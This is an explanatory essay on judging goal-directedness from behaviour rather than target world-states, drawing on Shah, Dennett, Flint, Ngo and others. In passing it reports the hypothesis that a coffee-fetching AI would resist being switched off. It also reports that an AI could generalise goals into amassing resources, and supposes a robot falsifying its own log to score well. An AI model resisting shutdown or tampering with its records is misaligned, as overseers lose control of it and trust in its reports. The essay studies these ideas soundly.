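# Goal-directedness judged by behaviour rather than by target world-states

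## What does it mean to judge goal-directedness from the outside?

A system is goal-directed when it acts for the sake of some goal. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists describe people, animals and some machines this way, but they disagree about what makes the description true. Some look inside the system for a represented goal or a search over plans, while others look only at what the system does. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call the first approach mechanistic and the second behavioural. The behavioural approach allows that a system might have a goal without trying to reach any state of the world, a possibility people tend to overlook when they think of goals in the everyday way.

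Suppose two robots are moving through a large building whose rooms connect by doors and staircases. The first is a novelty-seeker, an agent that acts to encounter many states or experiences that are new to it. It heads for rooms it hasn't entered, tries another route if a door is locked, and goes down a long, familiar corridor to reach an unexplored wing. The second is a dissimilar-action picker, which at each step chooses the action least like its last one, regardless of the result. It takes a staircase after a door and a door after a staircase. Neither robot has a final destination, yet most people would probably say that the first is after something and would hesitate to say the same of the second. Anyone with a theory of goal-directedness has to decide whether that reaction is right and what grounds it.

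Four terms help make the comparison exact. A world-state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including where the robot stands and which doors are locked. A history, or trajectory, is a sequence of world-states and actions over time, such as "in the hall, took the stairs, in the attic, took the door, on the roof". A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history it may face, such as "always leave by the leftmost exit" or "toss a coin at every junction". A utility function gives a number to each state or each history, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. For example, one utility function gives 1 to every state in which the robot is in the kitchen and 0 to all others, while another gives each history the number of different rooms the robot has entered.

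A common definition, which needs only the first of these terms, is that a goal is a world-state the agent tries to achieve. (Strictly, it is a set of world-states, since a robot bound for the kitchen can reach its goal whether the attic light is on or off.) Such an agent compares descriptions of the present state and the end state and works out steps from the first to the second. The biologist Ernst Mayr held a similar view. As Okasha (2022) reports in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Mayr thought that a goal-directed process has an endpoint and stops on reaching it, as a salmon stops homing when it reaches the stream where it was born. This works for the salmon and the robot bound for the kitchen, but not for the novelty-seeker, because a room stops being new as soon as the robot enters it. On this definition neither robot in the building has a goal, so the definition can't distinguish them.

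On the behavioural account, whether a system is goal-directed depends only on what it does, or would do, in different situations. It is goal-directed if it reliably brings about some kind of outcome, changing its actions as circumstances require. The outcome need not be a state in which the system comes to rest.

### A game with its rules reversed

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, described an agent as goal-directed from the outside if, for some goal, an observer can predict what the agent will do in new circumstances by working out which behaviour would best achieve that goal. Shah was examining an argument about the risks of advanced AI that depends on forecasts about cases nobody has yet observed. One such forecast is that a machine with the goal of fetching coffee will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it is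 off.

He illustrates this with two noughts-and-crosses players. One uses the minimax algorithm. It takes in the rules and the board, follows every line of play to its end, and picks the move that gives the best result if the opponent always makes the most damaging reply. The other looks up its move in a table that lists one for every position. Each of the nine squares is empty, a nought or a cross, so the table needs at most 3⁹ = 19,683 entries, and many of those boards could never arise in play. If whoever filled in the table copied the minimax player's moves, no one could tell the two players apart by watching their games.

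Suppose the rules are reversed, so that three in a row loses. Crosses are to move, with two crosses in the top row and the third square empty. Taking that square won under the old rules and is still the move listed in the table, so the table player completes the row and loses. The minimax player runs the same calculation with the new rules, scores that square as a loss and chooses another. It still plays optimally, while almost anyone can beat the table player.

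It is natural to say that one player was trying to win and the other never was. A difference in their behaviour supports this, and we can find it without looking inside either player, although it doesn't appear in any ordinary game. One could still describe the table player as trying to follow its table, but Shah thought this goal was so strange and complicated that perhaps it shouldn't count.

The table player would match the minimax player again if it had a second table for the reversed game and a way to register which rules are in force. Their play would differ again on a larger board, until the table player had a table for that board too. On the behavioural account, a table player whose tables covered every possible situation would be exactly as goal-directed as the minimax player. Defenders of mechanistic accounts reject this conclusion.

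Shah thought that searching through possible actions for the best one was neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to be goal-directed. It isn't necessary because, in his view, many humans are goal-directed without any goal built into the brain that they use to choose their actions. It isn't sufficient because an agent could search for an action whose name begins with the letter A. The dissimilar-action picker seems similar to that agent, since it also ranks actions by a feature of the actions themselves. Shah wanted to exclude goals of the letter-A kind but admitted that he did not know, in theory, how to draw the line. This is a serious gap, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories (the triviality problem).

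### Torpedoes, clocks and falcons

The method of judging purpose from the outside goes back at least to the Second World War. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces a short essay to that work. The essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms.

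*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying an object through its output, the changes it produces in its surroundings, and through the relation of that output to its input, the outside events that modify the object. It deliberately left out inner structure. It then divided behaviour for which the object supplies the energy into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, a "final condition" in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a roulette wheel and a clock do not. The clockmaker had a purpose and the clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement doesn't tend towards a final condition.

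The test that rules out the clock also rules out the novelty-seeking robot. Each leg of the robot's tour has a final condition, arrival in the next unseen room, but the tour as a whole has none. Yet it seems wrong to class the robot with the clock, because the robot looks for another way out when it is behind a locked door, whereas a clock in a locked cupboard ticks on exactly as before. Rosenblueth and his colleagues held both that purpose shows in behaviour and that it aims at an end state. The behavioural account requires only the first idea, which can hold without the second.

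Some of their other distinctions don't depend on the whole performance having an end state. They graded purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves, again judging only from the outside. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. They also conceded that the phrase "may be interpreted" is vague. They defended the concept of purpose by appealing to the physiology of voluntary action, which is odd for a paper on behaviouristic method. When a person lifts a glass of water to drink, they argued, the person selects the purpose and the muscles follow without separate commands. Most later theorists in the tradition looked for a firmer criterion in the behaviour itself.

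Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sums up the behavioural theory of goal-directedness in two conditions. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome, at least within a certain range. A falcon meets both conditions, since it will head for prey from anywhere in a field and adjust its flight if the prey moves or an obstacle gets in the way. Neither condition mentions desires or representations, so the theory's proponents could hope to explain goals in ordinary causal terms. Persistence also suggests a perturbation test, in which an experimenter changes the agent's situation and checks whether its actions change so that the same kind of outcome still results.

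An outcome in this sense doesn't have to be an endpoint. Tugby counts keeping body temperature at 37°C as goal-directed, although the system keeps succeeding without ever finishing. Both conditions still make sense if we replace "catches prey" with "keeps reaching rooms it has not seen".

Philosophers distinguish implicit from explicit goal-directedness. Implicit goal-directedness is a causal pattern in which behaviour converges on some result despite disturbances, whatever produces the convergence. Explicit goal-directedness requires the system to represent a goal-state. Researchers on animal behaviour often mean the explicit kind. As Okasha explains, they ask whether an animal's behaviour results from a mental representation of a goal. Two biologists who agree on the facts about a bacterium swimming towards oxygen can therefore differ over whether to call it goal-directed.

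Whether a system represents its goal is a separate matter from whether the goal is an end state. One robot might find unseen rooms by keeping a map and planning routes to the blank parts. Another might chalk every doorway it goes through and prefer unmarked ones. The second robot has no map and represents no goal, but it will keep finding new rooms for quite a while. It will probably do worse than the first when it can reach new rooms only by going back through several marked doorways. On the behavioural account, the two robots differ in goal-directedness only as far as their behaviour differs.

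### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Shah noticed that his characterisation of goal-directedness can be read in two ways. Saying that an observer can best predict an agent by supposing it has a goal may describe the agent, if the predictions are precise and correct. Or it may describe only the observer, who knows so little about the agent that supposing a goal is the best model available. People once explained wind and rain as the acts of gods, and stopped when they had better explanations. If all attributions of goals are like this, the behavioural account describes observers' ignorance rather than agents.

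The philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of belief and desire also rests on prediction and faces the same difficulty. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, one starts from the machine's physical state and applies the laws of nature, tracing energy through the circuits until the machine prints a move. This is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, except for simple predictions, such as that an unplugged machine will do nothing. From the design stance, one ignores the materials, assumes that the machine will work as designed, and follows the program. People predict when an alarm clock will ring in the same way, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the machine will do whatever is most rational, given its goals, the rules of chess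 and the information it has. The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best hope of predicting their moves was the intentional stance.

The condition about information fills a gap in Shah's short formula. A goal-directed agent doesn't always do what would best achieve its goal. The novelty-seeker may climb a staircase that ends at a brick wall if nothing in its history indicated the wall was there. To predict the agent well, an observer has to consider which action would best serve the goal as far as the agent could tell.

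In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, which sounds much like Shah's second reading. Dennett (1981) tried to discourage that interpretation in *True Believers*. He argued that an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street particle by particle, including the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker will order 500 shares. If they don't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order and made no difference to the market afterwards, they have missed a real pattern. Similarly, a physicist might calculate every turn of the novelty-seeker's wheels in the building and never notice that in a hundred other floor plans the robot would have taken a hundred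 other routes, nearly all of them to rooms it had not seen.

This seems a good answer to the objection that we attribute goals only because we don't know the physical details, since the Martians know all of them and the pattern is still there. But it doesn't show that every pattern picks out a single goal. Dennett allowed that two rival interpretations of a person might predict about equally well, and he worried about a lectern that could be described as wanting above all to stay where it is. He replied that this description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic. They find technical and conceptual problems in both the behavioural and the mechanistic approach, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

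### Every situation, including those nobody has recorded

In the behavioural account, "behaviour" means an agent's whole policy, π(a | h), which is the probability that the agent takes action a after history h. Two agents with the same policy are equally goal-directed on this account, whatever is inside them. The history includes everything the agent has been able to observe, such as an announcement that the rules of the game have changed. A recording of an agent covers only the few histories that occurred, and for each one it shows the action the agent took but not the probabilities.

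So a recording of a robot's moves can mislead. Suppose that doors and staircases alternate along one route through the building, and each leads to a new room. The novelty-seeker and the dissimilar-action picker may make the same moves until that pattern ends. Then both robots come through a door and find a staircase back down to the hall, next to a second door that opens on an unseen room. The dissimilar-action picker takes the staircase because it has just used a door, while the novelty-seeker takes the second door because it hasn't seen the room beyond.

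Philosophers in the cybernetic tradition had to look beyond recorded behaviour for a different reason. Early versions of their theory ascribed goals based on observed successes, so they had trouble with goals that a system never reaches. Tugby takes up Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching is consistent with the cat being after a mouse or a bird. One could reply that the cat would have gone after a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby argues that the obvious ways of turning this reply into a definition either meet counterexamples or become empty, and he explores the alternative that goal-directedness is an irreducible disposition. If it is, goals can't be defined in simpler terms. The behavioural account doesn't have to offer such a definition. At a minimum, it requires only that no two systems alike in everything they would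 do differ in how goal-directed they are.

Experiments can create some of the unrecorded situations. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Their movements might serve to keep either the light around them or their oxygen supply steady, and under an open sky the oxygen varies with the sunlight. An experimenter with a lamp can change the light without changing the oxygen. Wright concluded that steady light is the goal of the behaviour and steady oxygen is its function, the benefit it confers. Okasha doubts the biology and suggests that the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but the method doesn't depend on that detail.

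The philosopher Ernest Nagel favoured a behavioural definition of goal-directedness partly because nobody can observe the inner program that is supposed to guide an organism. Okasha objects that Nagel confuses how we tell whether something is goal-directed with what makes it so. The objection is fair, and Nagel's argument is even less help to an account that covers all situations. No experiment can test them all, so nobody can observe a complete policy either. A better defence starts from what people want the concept for. If they want to predict what a system will do, they can ignore any inner difference that would not affect its behaviour in any situation.

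Someone who judges goal-directedness by behaviour can still look inside the system. A program's source code may be the best evidence of what the program would do in cases nobody has run. On a mechanistic account, the insides are more than evidence. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* looks for an explicit representation of the goal and an explicit process that optimises it.

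The behavioural account also leaves open whether the system is conscious. Dennett made this point about the chess computer, arguing that treating it as if it had goals works whatever its material or origin, and whether or not it is conscious. Anyone who dislikes the word "desire" can use another and make the same predictions. Someone who calls the novelty-seeker goal-directed is predicting that the robot will still find its way to new rooms in a strange building with half the doors locked, and takes no view on whether it feels curious, or bored in rooms it knows.

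## Can an agent have a goal that is not a state of the world?

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants by ranking outcomes, but their mathematics leaves open what an outcome is. Their central theorem, proved by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. If the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), it chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function over outcomes. The outcomes must be mutually exclusive, but they could be world-states or whole histories.

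Richard Ngo set out both options in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He was examining a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent, meaning roughly that we won't be able to predict them making choices that defeat their own ends. On Ngo's first definition, outcomes are world-states and each state s has a fixed utility u(s). The value of being in a state is its utility plus whatever the agent can expect if it acts as well as possible from then on:

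V(s) = u(s) + maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. An agent is coherent if, for some function u, every choice it makes is the best available by this measure. The past matters only as evidence about the present and the future. In Ngo's second definition, outcomes are entire histories of the universe, so what the agent prefers next can depend on the past in any way.

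The two definitions differ on whether a traveller is irrational to pay $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller's preferences are over states, this looks irrational, since the traveller could have stayed put and kept the $150. If they are over histories, the traveller may just like going round in a circle, as passengers on a sightseeing cruise do. Yudkowsky had used a loop like this as an example of incoherence, so Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky meant preferences over states. But no theorem requires an agent's utility function to be over states, and Ngo knew of no compelling argument that advanced agents would have such preferences.

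Ngo thought that people often have goals that are not states of the world. A writer might hope to write a book so timeless that at least one person will read it every year for the next thousand years. Examining the world at a single moment, even the last one, wouldn't show whether the writer had succeeded. By then there may be no evidence of whether anyone read the book in its 412th year, or someone may have forged it. People who follow moral rules also care about what they do along the way, not only about how things end up. Ngo also gave the example of Eric Drexler's proposed AI services, which work within limits on time and resources. A single snapshot of the world doesn't show whether a service has kept to its limits.

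Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident these two definitions were useful, though he stood by his broad argument. For the novelty-seeker, we need only the distinction between states and histories. Every behaviour fits some preference over histories, so we learn less from finding one that fits the novelty-seeker than from showing that no useful ranking of places does.

### Three rooms

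Suppose a building has three rooms, A, B and C, with a door between each pair. In one run, the novelty-seeker starts in B, moves to A, and then goes to C because it has already seen B. In another run, it starts in C, moves to A, and then goes to B, although it faces the same two doors in A as in the first run.

No strict ranking of the rooms can explain both runs, because the robot chose C over B in the first and B over C in the second. We can explain both choices by counting the different rooms in the robot's actual history and comparing that with the count if it had chosen the other room.

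| Rooms entered, in order | Final room | Number of different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C (first run) | C | 3 |
| B, A, B (alternative) | B | 2 |
| C, A, B (second run) | B | 3 |
| C, A, C (alternative) | C | 2 |

Room B appears as the final room of a good history and of a bad one, and so does room C.

The ranking still fails if the robot plans ahead and values a room for where it leads as well as for itself. If the room is the whole state, V(B) and V(C) are fixed numbers that already include everything the robot can expect afterwards. The first run requires V(C) to be at least as high as V(B), and the second requires the reverse, so the two are equal. Repeating the argument for runs that pass through B or C in the middle shows that all three rooms have the same value.

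So the robot would have to be indifferent between the rooms. But an indifferent robot may do anything. It could shuttle between A and B forever without entering C, and still maximise the same utility function as the novelty-seeker. Indifference is consistent with the novelty-seeker's behaviour, but gives us no reason to expect it.

### Adding a record of the past

One reply is that the room is only part of the world-state, which also includes the robot's memory. The state can then be defined as the robot's present room paired with the set of rooms it has visited. On the two occasions when the robot stands in A, it is now in different states, (A, {A, B}) in the first run and (A, {A, C}) in the second. If a state's utility is the number of rooms in that set, moving to C is better on the first occasion and moving to B is better on the second. This removes the contradiction and makes "more rooms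 visited" a ranking of states.

The same method works whenever the agent's preferences depend on the past only through some summary that the present state reliably contains, but it requires many more states. A building with n rooms has n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of present room and visited set, since the set always includes the present room. Three rooms give 12 states, ten give 5,120, and thirty give about 16 billion. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, describe the same problem for an animal that earns a food pellet by visiting several locations in order, with a time limit on each stage. The state would need a variable for each location, recording whether the animal has been there, and a way to measure each interval. This can make learning difficult, but the goal can still in principle be defined in terms of states.

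I think the more serious problem is that "record" is ambiguous. It can mean a list of visited rooms that a theorist stipulates is always accurate. Such a list may contain facts about the past that have left no trace in the present, so the supposed state is really a shortened history. "Record" can also mean a physical thing, such as a log file or chalk marks on the doors. That is part of the present state of the world, but someone can lose or falsify it.

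Two agents that otherwise behave alike may act differently if they can falsify a record. Suppose the robot discovers that it can edit its own log. If it ranks states by the number of rooms in the log, it can add every room to the log without leaving the hall. If it ranks histories by the rooms it has really entered, it has no reason to add false entries and a reason not to, since they would lead it to skip rooms it hasn't seen. Ngo reports an example from Rohin Shah of a person who wants to play a great song in its entirety. This person wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest. A ranking of states by what the musician remembers would count that as a success.

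If someone wipes a novelty-seeking robot's only log overnight, the robot will tour the same rooms again in the morning. An observer who knows the full history will see repetition, but the robot may still be seeking novelty, because it has no record of visiting those rooms. The repetition shows that the robot's policy can depend on the past only through whatever information has survived.

Ngo considers the objection that physics never loses information. The laws of quantum mechanics seem to be reversible, so a complete microscopic description of the present might contain everything needed to work out the past. Ngo replies that our expectations about how an advanced AI will behave shouldn't depend on such low-level features of physics, and that if the objection does hold, preferences over states have all the same problems as preferences over histories.

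His second reply applies even without the physics. The traveller who comes back to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. Strictly speaking, the traveller is in a new state, so the journey was not a loop and no longer shows that the traveller is irrational. We usually ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we think they have been inconsistent, even though they now remember refusing the first offer. The axioms don't specify which details to ignore. We can't simply leave memory out either, because an agent that makes a detour through a bad place to learn something would then look incoherent.

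The added record answers the three-room argument, but only by putting enough of the past into the state. A ranking of rooms alone can't express a preference for novelty. If the state includes the entire past, no state ever recurs, and a ranking of states can fit any behaviour as easily as a ranking of histories can.

The claim that a novelty-seeker aims at no particular world-state needs some qualification. If a robot explores a finite building and keeps a reliable log of the rooms it has visited, the best states are those in which the log lists every room. One could say that the robot is heading for that set of states and has nothing left to do when it arrives. But the set contains a state for every room the robot might finish in, so the robot isn't heading for a particular place. Without traces of the past, such as the log, nothing would distinguish these states from the ones the robot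 was in when it started. If builders keep adding rooms, there is no best set, because every log could be longer.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states from success metrics. The robot's target state changes with each leg of its tour, but its success metric is always the number of different rooms it has entered.

### Optimising systems

Alex Flint's definition of optimisation in *The ground of optimization* is a good test for this way of describing the robot. Flint looks at how a whole physical system, the agent and its surroundings together, changes over time, rather than at what the agent wants. It is an optimising system if it tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations (the basin of attraction) into a much smaller target set, even when something disturbs it on the way.

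One of Flint's examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess, measures the slope of an error function at that guess, takes a small step downhill and repeats. If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, the later steps correct the change and the program still reaches the square root of two. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint's description of a team of builders is similar. If an intruder removes some walls at night, the builders put them back the next day, and the house still gets built.

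Billiard balls rolling around a table eventually come to rest, but if someone moves one ball, they come to rest in a different arrangement and have no tendency to return to the first. A capped bottle of water isn't goal-directed either, but for a different reason. The water stays inside, but the set of configurations it stays in is no smaller than the set it started from, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

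If we describe the novelty-seeker only by its location, it fails in much the same way as the bottle cap. It can start in any room and goes on to visit every room, so it never settles into a set of places smaller than the set it could have started from.

A robot can settle into a part of the building and keep moving, because Flint allows the target set to be a limit cycle, a sequence of states that the system repeats. A guard robot that patrols four corridors, and rejoins its circuit after a detour, would qualify, but the novelty-seeker has no such circuit. Flint's own example of a limit cycle is a satellite in orbit. This is puzzling, because elsewhere in the essay he says a satellite is not an optimising system, since it stays in its new orbit when pushed off course.

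Now suppose the configuration includes a reliable log. In a ten-room building, the log is complete in 10 of the 5,120 states, or one in 512. The novelty-seeker reaches one of these states from anywhere in the building, even if someone locks a door or carries it back to a room it has seen, so it now seems to meet Flint's definition. But a robot that picks its doors at random meets it too. As long as every room remains reachable, the random robot will eventually enter them all, whatever disturbs it. The count of visited rooms can't go down, so it easily reaches its maximum.

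We can deal with this by setting a deadline. Flint suggests a finite time horizon for a different reason, which is that every isolated system eventually decays into disorder. Suppose that each of the ten rooms has a door to every other, and that the robot has twelve moves. The novelty-seeker needs only nine, so it will still see every room if someone uses up three moves by carrying it back to familiar rooms. A robot that chooses at random among the nine doors sees all ten rooms within twelve moves about 3% of the time, even if nobody interferes. With a hundred moves, the random robot succeeds more than 99.99% of the time, so we would learn almost nothing from a complete tour about how the robot chooses.

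Flint's definition can therefore be restated for histories. The restated version starts with a deadline and a set of histories that random movement would seldom produce by then. A system optimises for that set if, from a wide range of starting points, it usually produces a history in the set, and continues to do so when disturbed. Recovery has a slightly different meaning here, because the robot can't undo the part of the history that has already happened and can only make good use of its remaining moves.

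A drawback of the restatement is that someone has to pick the deadline and decide what counts as moving at random. Flint's original definition also depends on such choices, since an observer has to say which configurations to consider and how small the target set must be. Flint relaxes the definition for a person trying to make money. The target is a high bank balance, which he notes has no upper bound, so the system follows a gradient and never reaches a fixed point. The same is true of a novelty-seeker in a building that keeps growing. *Defining optimization*, a page from a research group's wiki, describes an exact definition as hard to pin down and lists trivial optimisation among the difficult cases.

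A system that passes the restated test may still not have a goal. Flint counts a tree as an optimising system because it grows towards its full size from a seed or a stump, but he does not count it as a goal-directed agent. He treats optimising systems as the wider class and sets aside whether optimisation requires an intention.

### Preferring some experiences to others

Flint asks whether a system moves into a given set of configurations, whereas Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, use the goal to decide what the states are. In their framework, an experience is a finite sequence of observations and actions, h = o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ. In a given environment, each policy produces a probability distribution over experiences. A goal is a preference relation over these distributions, specifying which of any two the agent prefers or whether it finds them equally good.

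Distributions over experiences that are equally good for a given goal form a group called a telic state, from the Greek word for an end. The set of telic states for a goal g is Δ(H)/~g, where Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over experiences and ~g means "equally good with respect to g". Earlier work instead defined a goal as a subset of the future states an agent might reach.

The 2025 paper gives the example of someone choosing between six routes from home to a park. If they only want to reach the park, the six routes are equally good and belong to one telic state. If they also want a cup of coffee on the way, the routes that pass their favourite café form one telic state and the rest form another. The idea that goals determine which differences matter comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He held that a thirsty person groups various objects together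 as cups because they can all be used for drinking, and that the objects have no deeper similarity. The same idea would apply to sunburn and ice cream, since we can ignore a difference between two experiences if it makes neither of them better or worse for the goal.

The novelty-seeker's goal fits into this framework as a ranking of distributions by the expected number of different rooms in the experience. In the three-room building, a robot that starts in B and always goes to A and then C is in the same telic state as one that starts in B and always goes to C and then A. This is because both see three different rooms, even though they finish in different ones.

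Some goals require ranking distributions over histories rather than ranking individual histories and taking averages. Suppose a night watchman wants to be unpredictable, so he tosses a coin each evening to choose between two routes. He prefers the coin toss to taking either route for certain. No utility function over a single night's rounds can express this preference, because the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the two routes' utilities, which can't be higher than both.

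Amir and colleagues also tried to work out the goals of real animals from their behaviour. In the experiment they analysed, a rat sniffed an odour and then poked its nose into a well on the left or the right to get sugar water. Some odours indicated which well would pay out, and another left the rat free to choose. In each block of trials one well gave a larger amount or a shorter wait, without any signal to the rat. They scored each experience h with the formula

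g(h) = β₁(big − small amounts) + β₂(short − long waits) + β₃(right − left pokes)

where each bracket is a difference between two counts. They then looked for the weights β that gave a rat's experiences the highest average score per trial, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on simulated rats that met the same odours and chose sides at random. The real rats had significantly larger weights for amount and waiting time, but not for side.

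The comparison with random rats is essential because the fitting procedure always gives the most weight to the most lopsided counts, and a count may be lopsided due to how the task works rather than what the rat is after. Even with the comparison, the procedure can only find goals of the form the experimenters wrote down.

Novelty doesn't have that form. Suppose we score the three-room histories by giving every visit to a room a fixed weight and adding up the weights. C then needs more weight than B to explain the first run but less to explain the second, which is the same contradiction as before. Amir and colleagues also consider goals that add up weights for transitions between observations and actions. These fail in the same way, because the step from A to C would have to weigh both more and less than the step from A to B. They treat standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns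 from numerical rewards, as the special case of maximising a count of particular observations. Algorithms that reward novelty avoid this problem by lowering the reward for a place as the agent revisits it. The general definition of a goal as a preference over distributions can include novelty, because it doesn't limit which features of an experience can matter.

But the framework's definition by itself allows a preference for any pattern in an agent's experience, so we still need some other reason to ascribe one goal to an agent rather than another. Amir and colleagues hope to find some of the evidence in the brain. They predict, for example, that the brain will represent the motivational side of two sequences of experience differently only if the animal prefers one of them, though they call these predictions speculative.

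### What counts as new

A preference for new rooms also depends on what makes a room new. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo addresses the general problem by suggesting that we describe an agent's goals in terms of whatever concepts the agent has, instead of as utility functions over states of the world. These may be concepts of outcomes in the world, moral rules or the agent's own thoughts. So an agent can have the goal of keeping its promises or seeing new things, and nobody has to translate that goal into a ranking of world-states.

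On this view, an agent's goals extend to new circumstances in the same way as its concepts do. An agent trained in a simulation might carry over its attitudes towards simulated objects to their real-world counterparts. An agent always rewarded for accumulating resources might come to have the goal of amassing as many as possible, far beyond anything in its training. Ngo uses this to explain how an AI could acquire very large-scale goals from small-scale tasks. He admits that predicting an agent's behaviour in this way seems intractable, because we would need to know which concepts it will have, how they will generalise and how it will reason with them.

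Ngo proposes this as part of an account of what goes on inside an agent, and he thinks purely behavioural definitions are inadequate. But an agent's concepts also affect what it does. For example, two novelty-seeking robots might tell rooms apart differently, one by position and the other by appearance. In a building where every room looks different, they could take the same route. In a hotel with two hundred identical bedrooms, the first robot has two hundred rooms to see, while the second loses interest after one. Someone who had watched them only in the first building could tell them apart by repainting a room both had visited, since the robot that goes by appearance would come back to look at it.

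## If every behaviour fits some goal, what does the behavioural account rule out?

If goals can concern whole histories, and each agent can sort its experiences in its own way, it becomes hard to find any behaviour that no goal would fit. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argued that there isn't any. One of his examples is a robot that does nothing but twitch. Suppose its policy specifies a twitch for every possible history, and define a utility function over histories and actions:

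U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The twitching robot perfectly maximises U because it scores 1, the highest possible score, at every step, and any agent that departs from its policy scores less. We assumed nothing about the robot's policy, so the same construction works for every policy, which is the triviality problem.

For a finished recording of a robot's behaviour, a utility function can simply give 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to all others. If the robot twitches 15 times, each to the left or right, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences, and each is optimal for its own utility function. Someone who knows only that the robot maximises some utility function therefore can't rule out any of them.

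Considering what the robot would do in situations that never occurred doesn't, by itself, rule anything out. The robot could face any of 32,767 partial sequences of twitches, counting the empty one at the start, and its policy specifies the next twitch for each. The number of such policies has 9,864 digits, and Shah's construction makes each policy optimal for some goal.

The construction needs a small correction if the agent can break down. Suppose the policy's third twitch always snaps the robot's power cable, so a robot that follows the policy scores 3. A robot that did something else at the third step, then followed the policy for seven more, would score 9. We can fix this by awarding no points after the first departure from the policy. Policies that use chance are a partial exception. A robot that tosses a coin before each twitch maximises only functions that rate both twitches equally,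 and those functions fit a robot that always twitches left just as well.

Shah was responding to an argument that a very intelligent AI must maximise expected utility, and must therefore be goal-directed and dangerous. He accepted that we can describe such an AI as a maximiser, but thought the description ruled out no behaviour. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't rule any out either, because it takes an agent's preferences as given. If the agent knows exactly what each action will lead to, most of the axioms don't apply, and its preferences only have to be transitive. An observer can meet that requirement by ranking whatever history the agent chose above the ones it passed up.

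Shah gave two more examples of maximisers that don't seem goal-directed. One always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A. The other follows a policy that assigns a random action to each history. Nobody can exploit these agents by offering them a series of bad trades, since they don't seem to want anything. Shah thought such agents could even be intelligent. The twitching robot, for example, might contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on how it twitches.

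One possible fix is to allow only utility functions over world-states. That would give the theory some content, but it would also exclude the novelty-seeker, whose behaviour no useful ranking of rooms can explain. If we allow functions over histories to include the novelty-seeker, we also include the dissimilar-action picker, which maximises the number of steps at which its action differs from the previous one.

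Beliefs make it even easier to fit a goal to any behaviour. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo pointed out that any finite sequence of actions is sensible given some set of starting beliefs. For example, a robot that rolls into the same wall fifteen times might be seeking novelty and be sure that the wall is about to open. Ngo concluded that it would be better to give up formal coherence as a predictor of behaviour and use Shah's informal idea of goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. Anyone who wants a less subjective account has to say which utility functions count as goals.

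### Outcomes that someone might care about

Replying to Ngo, Wei Dai suggested restricting what counts as an outcome, to rescue Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. The claim rests on the idea that whatever process produces an agent, such as a designer or natural selection, will tend to correct behaviour that is clearly wasteful by its own standards. Wei Dai proposed treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to care about the difference between them. A utility function must then give both histories the same number.

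This deals with the twitching robot, because nobody is likely to care which of the 32,768 sequences it performs. The sequences therefore all belong to one outcome, and the only utility functions that fit the robot are indifferent between them. Amir and colleagues' telic states also group experiences, but for one goal at a time, while Wei Dai's outcomes have to serve every likely goal at once. Outcomes would still differ by the number of different rooms a robot has entered, because many people and animals care whether a place is new to them.

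The proposal depends on facts about which goals are likely. Shah had already agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but he stressed that this was an empirical claim about the people who build agents, not a consequence of the theorems. Ngo similarly replied to Wei Dai that coherence arguments don't help us much if we have to argue from facts about which goals to expect.

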